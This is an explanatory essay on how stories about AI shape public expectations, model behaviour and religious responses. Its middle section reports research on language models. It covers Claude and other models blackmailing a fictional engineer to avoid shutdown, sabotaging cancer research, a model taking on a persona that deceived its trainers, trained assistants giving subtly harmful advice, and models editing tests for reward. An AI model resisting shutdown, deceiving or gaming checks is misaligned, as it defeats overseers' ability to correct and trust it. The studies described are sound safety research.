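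We can't tell from these incidents how common such behaviour is, either. Raghavan and Schneier picked them because they went wrong, and newspapers don't report routine successes, such as an agent booking a gym class in the normal way. A genie coefficient wouldn't quite fill this gap, because it would measure how agents behave in tests designed to elicit such behaviour. To learn the rate in everyday use, somebody would have to examine a random sample of ordinary tasks, including those nobody complained about.

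## How much do stories shape what people expect of AI?

Unlike Turing, Good and Vinge, most people leave no record of the stories they have read. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), has wondered how debates about autonomous weapons would differ if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. To answer that, we would need to know what people would expect of AI if they had never come across such stories. We can't learn this from a catalogue of stories, and we can learn only a little from a single survey or set of interviews. Questioning the same people twice helps, and a randomised experiment is better still.

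### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal reviewed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with the fear that comes with it. For example, a machine that frees people from work may also leave them with nothing to do. The list describes what writers have imagined, but it doesn't show that readers believe any of it.

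Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to survey the British public about all eight ideas. *Scary Robots* reports the results of this online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. People rated how they felt about each idea and how likely they thought it was on ten-point scales. The table counts only the top three and bottom three points on each scale.

| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
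|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that we live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
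| Alienation | Make us prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Two of the four hopes, the perfect friend and the smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited. The "uprising" figures are less dramatic than they look, because the wording mentions powerful computers but not a revolt. People were also asked whether they had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", so their answers don't distinguish between a *Terminator* film, a newspaper and a chat with a neighbour.

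Before seeing these ideas, 622 people described AI as they would to a friend. A quarter of them mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues think is partly because films usually give AI a body. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or a television series.

### What comes to mind first

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing they thought of when they thought about AI. About 29 per cent mentioned robots and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 American adults to a similar question in February 2026. Chatbots were named by 29 per cent, while robots and science fiction together accounted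 for 8 per cent.

The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because Pew asked people to name a technology, while Brewer and colleagues let them name anything. But the drop is large, and it came after chatbots had become familiar. People may rely on films for their picture of AI mainly when they have no other source.

Experts seem to have overestimated how much films shape the public's idea of AI. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the public would probably associate AI with a robot uprising from science fiction. In 2020 some people did, but far more just said "robots" or "computers".

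### Imagining a future and expecting it

People mention fiction much more in long interviews. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half after. None was studying science or engineering. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and asked separately what the student really expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who denied that it had influenced them. Only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

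In Vicsek and Pinter's study, students easily imagined bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships, and one simply answered "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were mostly smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. But few students expected futures like those in the films. They tended to think that the films exaggerate a real problem, or that such things might happen in 100 or 200 years. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction strongly affects what people can imagine, but has a weaker and less direct effect on what they think will happen.

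The distinction is useful, but the interviews can't show that films caused the difference. Everyone in the study had grown up around the same films, so there was nobody to compare them with. One student said that a future where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. If so, bad futures might be easier to describe even for someone who had never seen a film.

Stories can also make people less worried. A few students found the films so negative that they came to think better of AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. If a film frightens some viewers and reassures others, the average survey response could hide both effects.

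The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied more on their own experience of AI, but a brief experience may not change much. In April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 people, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). The conversation affected their narrower feelings about AI but not their overall view.

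### What AI researchers say about their reading

Singler's claim that stories directly influence AI researchers needs evidence from the researchers themselves. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty of them in the UK about what they read for pleasure. They found that literature plays a role in six areas:

- what researchers choose to work on
- why they went into the field
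- how they form a community
- how they explain their work to outsiders
- how they think about ethics
- how they picture the future of technology and society.

Only the last is directly about expectations. A pilot study of twenty interviews can show that such influences exist, but not how common or strong they are. People can also be wrong about their own motives. Someone who loved both Asimov and computers at twelve may credit Asimov with a career that the computers would have led to anyway.

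Historians can check people's memories against letters and notes from the time. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature influenced Simon's life and work. That is good evidence about Simon, but most AI researchers don't leave an archive to study in this way.

### Following viewers over time

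Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of their American respondents in the autumn of 2020, about six months after the first interview. They measured support for AI by asking about its development, public funding for research and a possible ban. People who followed technology news nearly every day had become about 0.3 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it. Watching science fiction made no significant difference by itself.

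Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. The published coefficients imply that each step up in viewing (from a few times a month to a few times a week, for example) went with a gain of about 0.2 points among people who followed technology news nearly every day but rarely discussed technology, and a loss of about 0.25 among those with the opposite habits. Brewer and colleagues had predicted that news would make viewers more favourable, because most coverage of AI at the time was positive. But both groups are extreme cases, and all the combinations of habits together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's later views.

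This is better evidence than a single survey because it takes account of what people thought at the start. For the same reason, it can't detect effects that stories had before the study began. If *The Terminator* had turned someone against AI in 1984, they would already have been against it in March 2020, and the study would have found no change.

Every study that only observes people has two further problems. First, people choose what they watch, and someone who already worries about machines may enjoy films about them or avoid them. Second, people may find a film realistic because it shows what they already expect. In a US survey by Nader, Toprac and colleagues, people who found AI on screen realistic were more likely to think of AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot. The films may have persuaded them, but it is at least as likely that their expectations came first.

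Stories also draw on science, so a story and a fear can have the same source. When engineers showed the public a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Oxford University Press (2018) quotes this along with other newspaper warnings about early computers, including one that people would become button-pushers serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". The journalists may well have had *R.U.R.* in mind, but they were reacting to a real machine. A reader who then saw a film about a sinister computer might already have been afraid of computers.

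### Experiments on films and killer robots

Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment that Bingaman and others published in 2021. Participants saw either menacing AIs from films, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* series, or friendly helper robots. They also received a message that presented AI either as progress or as a danger out of control. Chance decided what each participant saw, so their own tastes can't explain the result. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the message about danger, and highest among those who got the friendly robots with the message about progress. A picture from a film may therefore influence people mainly by strengthening a message that it fits. But the experiment tested pictures, and a two-hour story may affect people differently.

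The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the common claim that films make people afraid of autonomous weapons. They report in Good Authority that they asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of such weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, to bring the films to mind. This had no significant effect on their views overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do. Carpenter had also found no significant effect from the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are scary.

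The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and even more so if the film questions came first. The first finding is only a correlation, and fans differ from other people in many ways. The second is experimental, but it comes from a small group, and such results often disappear when somebody repeats the study.

Young and Carpenter suggest that films have little effect on most people's views of foreign policy. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because it reminded people of films they had already seen. If a film had changed someone's mind ten years earlier, they would oppose the weapons whichever questions came first. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. An experiment with 500 people in each half will usually detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely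 answers vary), but can easily miss a smaller one.

### Experiments on thoughts of God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants. It found that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, on choices ranging from food and films to mutual funds and dental procedures.

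To explain this, Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. This explanation doesn't require people to see AI as a kind of god. Karataş and Cutright also tested whether the effect came from God and AI seeming similarly mysterious, and found no support for that.

The effect is now in doubt. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found no significant effect. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say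 why the five had failed. Karataş and Cutright, in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), pointed to how well participants had followed the instructions and what they had thought of AI beforehand as possible reasons. They may be right, but an effect that is so hard to reproduce probably has little influence on what people think of AI in everyday life.

Surveys of religious people point the other way. *God or the Machine?* (2026), based on 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious Americans, links stronger religiosity to more negative views of AI. Here too it is hard to tell cause from effect. Religion may put some people off AI, but the influence may also run in reverse. In an experiment for *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about recent advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI became less religious, at least temporarily.

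### How to measure the effect of a film

None of these experiments showed anyone a whole film about AI, and most measured whether people approve of AI or would take its advice, not what they expect of it. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons without expecting them to ever attack their owners.

Films can change attitudes on other subjects. DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024) reports that people who watched *Just Mercy*, a film about a wrongly convicted man, felt more empathy for prisoners and were more supportive of reforming the US justice system. Researchers could run a similar study on AI by showing *The Terminator* to a random half of participants and an equally tense film without AI to the rest. Several months later, interviewers could ask everyone, without mentioning the films, how likely they thought various outcomes were, from job losses to human extinction.

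The study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For a *d* of 0.1, each group would need 1,600 people at the final interview. If 38 per cent dropped out, as in Brewer and colleagues' study, the researchers would need to start with about 2,600 in each group, or 5,200 in all.

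Even this would measure only the effect of one more film on people who have known about killer robots since childhood. The student who had never seen *The Terminator* would not be a useful comparison, because he already knew the story. To estimate the effect of a whole culture's stories, researchers would need places where those stories arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to people's views of technology. If a licensing dispute delayed a popular series about AI by a year in some regions, they could compare what people in each region expected during that year.

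## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Researchers can test how stories about AI affect a language model by training the same model twice, changing only the text about AI in its training data, and comparing the results. A comparable experiment on people would require raising two groups on different stories, which researchers can't do.

### Why a model might copy a story

Companies build a chatbot in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of human writing. In *post-training*, the company trains it to be a helpful assistant by having it imitate good answers and by rewarding answers and actions that score well. Much of the pretraining text is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding that fiction made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books Meta used to train its LLaMA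 model, though books are only part of what these models are trained on.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text in a fitting way. If a text begins with engineers about to shut down an AI, a fitting continuation may be whatever AIs usually do at that point in a story. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that AI systems misbehave partly because their training text describes AI systems misbehaving. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to this hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a post published under the pen name TurnTrout. He was thinking of fiction, but also of blog posts and research papers that predict powerful AIs will have bad goals.

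In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner pointed out that the misbehaviour people find in AI systems closely matches what others had already described online. Those writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have helped to cause the behaviour. Turner called this last explanation "pretty hypothetical" at the time but thought the mechanism was probably real.

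One incident suggests that a model can copy an AI it has read about. Anthropic had published transcripts from an experiment in which an AI deceived its trainers. While training Claude 4, the company found that the model sometimes took on that AI's persona, probably because it had read the transcripts. The transcripts were recent research documents, so the incident doesn't show that models also copy fictional AIs such as HAL 9000.

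### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained each version on about 550 billion *tokens*, or word fragments.

The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the text in all. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in the third version's set and well in the fourth's. Some were science fiction or film plots, and others imitated news articles, lectures and research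 papers.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and none of the added documents matched them.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, textbook situations |
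|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last row shows the strongest result, because the improvement carried over to situations that the documents had not covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They added six percentage points to the score in situations that the documents covered and nothing in the others. A model that guessed at random would make the bad choice half the time, so a score of 51 per cent may only mean that the model had no consistent preference. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that everyday writing about AI has some effect. But the filter also removed friendly and neutral writing about AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to frightening stories.

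All four models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary model, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to remove. Timing also matters, since bad examples had a lasting effect when they appeared only near the end of pretraining. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

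Good examples also worked when added late in pretraining. A model trained on them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining made bad choices 15 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 per cent for a model trained on them throughout. A company could therefore add them to a model it already has. Models trained on the examples scored two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

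The experiment's main weakness is that the models only picked answers in a quiz. They were too small to work as agents, and a model that picks the right answer may act differently when it has a task to finish.

### Claude and the blackmail

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for the cause. Training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, whether in the part meant to make Claude well behaved or elsewhere. Or Claude's safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

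They think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test it was acting as an agent. In their account, Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it "most likely learned" those expectations from science fiction.

Part of their evidence comes from a related test in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario called it something other than Claude. This makes sense if the safety training had become attached to the character called Claude, and the model relied on older habits when it played someone else. But it misbehaved fairly often under its own name too, and the test doesn't show where the older habits came from.

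The other evidence comes from an attempt to reduce blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's *constitution*, the document setting out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or keeping calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts as well as its actions. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on a large set of these stories and of documents about the constitution. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, so the stories had an effect of their own. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

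This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but only indirect evidence about what caused the blackmail. Stories about a kind and thoughtful AI might help wherever the bad behaviour came from, just as a painkiller can stop a headache without showing what caused it. In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations, unrelated to science fiction, in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour nearly to zero in three tests, including the blackmail one. To find the original cause, Anthropic could pretrain a model without science fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues tested is the closest to this, but they tested it on quiz questions rather than on blackmail.

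Anthropic sounded surer in public. *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026) quotes a post in which the company said it believed the "original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Vermes suggests a critic might ask why the company doesn't take responsibility instead of blaming everything humanity has written. The criticism is fair even if the hypothesis is right, because Anthropic chose Claude's training data and how to train it afterwards.

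### Stories without machines

People in novels commit blackmail too, and a model could have learned it from them. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tests whether an AI assistant picks up traits from human characters. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. The situations in these conversations differed from those in the stories, so the model had learned something more general than a set of phrases.

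A model can even pick up an attitude that no character states. In another set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language showed they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained on neutral versions.

The assistant learned most from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, whenever somebody told the characters not to do something, helpful ones started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of tests and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent.

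If pretraining works the same way, HAL might be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is courteous and useful until the crew plan to disconnect it. Nobody has tested this, and pretraining may well work differently. These models were trained on thousands of similar stories in a row just before the test, whereas a novel in a pretraining dataset is one text among many millions.

### Does the effect last?

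In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported OpenAI's test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to solve mathematics and coding problems. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden differences between them.

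On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on text about bad AIs did better than the one trained on text about good AIs. The blackmail test was an exception, since training on good examples did help there. When the models worked as agents, on tasks such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

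In the conversations, both kinds of document gave results at least as good as using no documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AIs in them behave. OpenAI's experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic used different documents, about its own model's character, and followed them with safety training. OpenAI's experiment also tested only one set of documents, and using more documents or introducing them earlier might have had a larger effect.

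*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

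The researchers then repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, so anyone who had only talked to it would have missed the change. In the reverse case, a model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, but 46 per cent after a few examples that favoured the charter.

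Early reading therefore seems to matter most where later training gives a model no guidance. In another version of the experiment, the practice examples never demonstrated two of the charter's rules. The model followed those rules 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter, and 19 per cent if it hadn't. Claude's blackmail fits this pattern, since its safety training had hardly covered work as an agent. A little training can apparently undo the effects of a lot of reading, which is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about old films. But it can undo the effects of good reading just as easily, so stories about honest robots may not stop a coding model from editing its tests if it earns rewards for doing so.

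*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's view that the problem could become far worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because training text portrays those much more negatively than ordinary assistants. A model that no longer saw itself as an assistant might behave like the superhuman machines it had read about, much as Claude behaved worse under another name. Today's experiments can't settle whether this would happen. Human writing also contains benevolent superhuman minds, such as Aquinas's loyal angels, but a model might not see itself as one of them.

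### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

If frightening text makes AI systems behave worse, people who warn about AI could help cause what they fear. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, has faced this criticism of its work. It replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which dates from the time of Claude 4, before the experiments of 2026.

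The group mainly argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude's pretraining data included stories about the Terminator, but Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and even its faults, such as flattery, tend to come from what post-training rewarded. The group worries more about training on hard tasks, which could teach an AI to pursue success and treat every rule as an obstacle.

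It also argues that one more scenario would make little difference, since models are trained on almost everything people have written. If such text turned out to be harmful, companies could leave it out of the training data, which would be much easier than persuading the whole world to stop discussing the subject. And if bad stories can make an AI worse, good ones should make it better. The group compares relying on silence to sitting in a self-driving car that takes its destination from all human text, and begging people never to mention Death Valley.

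The first argument has held up fairly well, although the blackmail shows what can happen when post-training has a gap. The argument that any one text is a drop in the ocean is less convincing for text about a particular model. Claude 4 seems to have picked up a persona from one set of published transcripts, and the AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that an AI might identify with the AI in its scenario if the scenario proved accurate enough. Even so, the case for leaving such text out of the training data is strong. If the text is harmful, companies will learn to filter it only because somebody has described the danger.

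Turner agrees that the remedy is to change how companies train AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked for a disclaimer on the 2025 post, and Turner added one saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions.

According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful text. Companies could instead label stories about AI as good or bad during pretraining, so that the model learns to recognise bad ones that nobody labelled. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a different reason for filtering. A model that never reads about companies' security measures will have to work out for itself how to get round them, and may make mistakes that give it away.

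Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than filtering. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, complains that people have told AI models a lot of "scary bedtime stories" and wants to give them better ones. Useful stories may still need a temptation, since in many of the documents that Tice and colleagues used, the AI considers doing something bad and decides against it.

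Anthropic also addresses the old stories in Claude's constitution, writing that Claude is "not the robotic AI of science fiction" and need not see itself through earlier ideas of AI. It adds that people's fears about AI don't necessarily apply to Claude, which may have a chance to prove them wrong. Denials may not be the best way to teach this, since Baines and colleagues cite research in which models learned imperfectly from documents that contained negations. Anthropic itself seems unsure whether the old fears apply. It warns that flawed training may have given Claude bad values without Claude knowing, and asks Claude not to resist if Anthropic decides to correct it or shut it down.

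## What do living religions and non-Western traditions make of advanced AI?

Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly because of AI. Soon after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution and that the Church now had to respond to another. A year later he devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the condition of workers.

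The new encyclical's first biblical image is the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start to build a tower to reach heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. Readers can take this as a warning about builders who accept no limits, or about all of humanity joining in a single project. The first reading suits Pope Leo, who wants governments to regulate AI, while the second is closer to the fears of the investor Peter Thiel, one of the pope's fiercest critics.

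### Can a machine be intelligent?

Leo's predecessor, Francis, had already approved a long note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). Two Vatican departments issued it on 28 January, the feast day of Thomas Aquinas, and much of its argument comes from him. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions that some people expect AI to become superintelligent, that others fear this and that others would welcome it, but it makes no forecast of its own. Its main claim is that "intelligence" means one thing in people and another in machines.

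When the note calls a machine intelligent, it means this in a functional sense, referring to how well the machine performs tasks. It treats human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and the search for truth and God. It also repeats Aquinas's distinction between step-by-step reasoning and direct insight. A footnote adds that even a future AI that seemed truly intelligent would still be intelligent only in the functional sense.

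No test of ability could overturn this position, because it concerns whether the performance involves thinking. It also doesn't conflict with most predictions of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether the machine is conscious, so a Catholic could accept that an AI will outdo people in nearly every field and still deny that it thinks. The note is less consistent about morality, because it describes AI's limits as inherent but says only that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment.

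In the note, the Vatican says that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival demands serious attention, a point it raises while discussing autonomous weapons. But it considers malicious people a more immediate problem than machines that escape control.

Other religious bodies have mostly addressed the ordinary uses of AI. In January 2023, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, and a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate joined the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life in supporting the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM had signed in 2020. Its signatories call for systems that people can understand, that don't discriminate and that somebody is responsible for. Buddhists and leaders of other Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024. The principles don't depend on what a superhuman mind would be, which is partly why people with very different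 ideas about God can agree to them.

### The charge of idolatry

The sharpest criticism in the Vatican's Antiqua et Nova is that people who turn to AI for meaning may end up putting something they made in God's place, which is idolatry. The document quotes Psalm 115, which mocks idols that have mouths but can't speak, and says that AI is more seductive because it can speak, or at least seems to. It also cites Revelation 13, where the image of the beast is given the power of speech. It concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and become slaves to their own work.

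Judaism and Islam have similar teachings. In the twelfth century, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides explained in the *Mishneh Torah* how idolatry began. People first honoured the stars as God's servants, believing that God wanted this, but over the generations they forgot God and worshipped only the stars. On this account, idolatry can start with respect for something that really is impressive, even if nobody thinks at first that it is a god.

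The Qur'an criticizes the Israelites for worshipping a golden calf that lowed but could neither speak to them nor guide them (7:148). A chatbot can do both, so a Muslim who wants to condemn devotion to AI needs a different reason. The Qur'an offers one in its treatment of the jinn, whom some people worshipped even though they were only created beings. Augustine said much the same about demons, and in both traditions a being can know more than humans do without deserving worship.

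This makes idolatry a charge about how people treat AI, not about what AI will be able to do. The note sometimes confuses the two, as when it calls AI a "pale reflection of humanity" because people design it and train it on human work. But a machine's human origin doesn't limit it to human ability. The draughts program that Wiener described could already beat the man who had programmed it. The quotation from the Book of Wisdom, that a man is better than his idol because he is alive, is a sounder basis for the charge. It would also apply to a superintelligence that wasn't alive.

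### The Antichrist as a regulator

Thelot casts superintelligence as the Antichrist, while Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, casts the Antichrist as someone who would stop it. Thiel explained this view in four private lectures at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

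Thiel argues that frightened people will accept a world government to protect them, and that the Antichrist will take control of it. He cites Matthew 24:6 for the idea that the Antichrist will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon, and 1 Thessalonians 5:3 for the idea that he will promise "peace and safety". Thiel therefore calls Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He thinks the United States could become the centre of this world government or the main resistance to it.

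Thiel has since developed the argument in a July 2026 essay, written with Sam Wolfe for the magazine *First Things* and described in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The essay relies on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who brings peace and offers each Christian church what it has always wanted. Most Christians accept, but when an old monk called John asks the Antichrist what he himself believes about Christ, he can't answer.

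John exposes the Antichrist by asking about his faith. The Antichrist's policies would not have given him away, since a good ruler might have offered the same things. Thiel's description has the same problem, because it fits an honest campaigner for AI safety as well as a false one. It also fits Thiel himself, who gave about eight hours of lectures on the end of the world. In Paul's letter, the people who talk of "peace and safety" don't expect the disaster, so they sound less like Yudkowsky than like someone who thinks AI needs no regulation.

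Thiel also made a more ordinary argument at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he said that Leo was in effect working for the Chinese Communists, because the encyclical might slow down American AI companies but would not affect Chinese ones. It is fair to ask whether limits would affect only American companies, and people can discuss that without mentioning the Antichrist. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theology prevents such discussion, since nobody can debate the details of a rule in good faith with someone who thinks the rule serves ultimate evil.

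Catholic reactions have been largely hostile. When Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). The theologian Massimo Faggioli called the *First Things* essay extreme, but told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel truly believes we are living in the end times.

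### Churches and oracles

A few people have tried to make AI an object of worship. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* quotes its stated purpose from tax documents: "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reports that the church was dissolved at the end of 2020.

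Levandowski revived it in late 2023 and said that it had "a couple thousand people". The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* looked for them online and found little apart from legal filings, articles and a Reddit group with 342 members, one of whom was the reporter. Joining a Reddit group doesn't make someone a worshipper, so the number of active believers may be very small.

Many more people ask chatbots for spiritual help. Christianity Daily reports a November 2025 poll of 1,514 American adults in which 30 per cent of all respondents, and 34 per cent of practising Christians, agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could also agree with that statement, so the figures don't measure how many people treat AI as an oracle.

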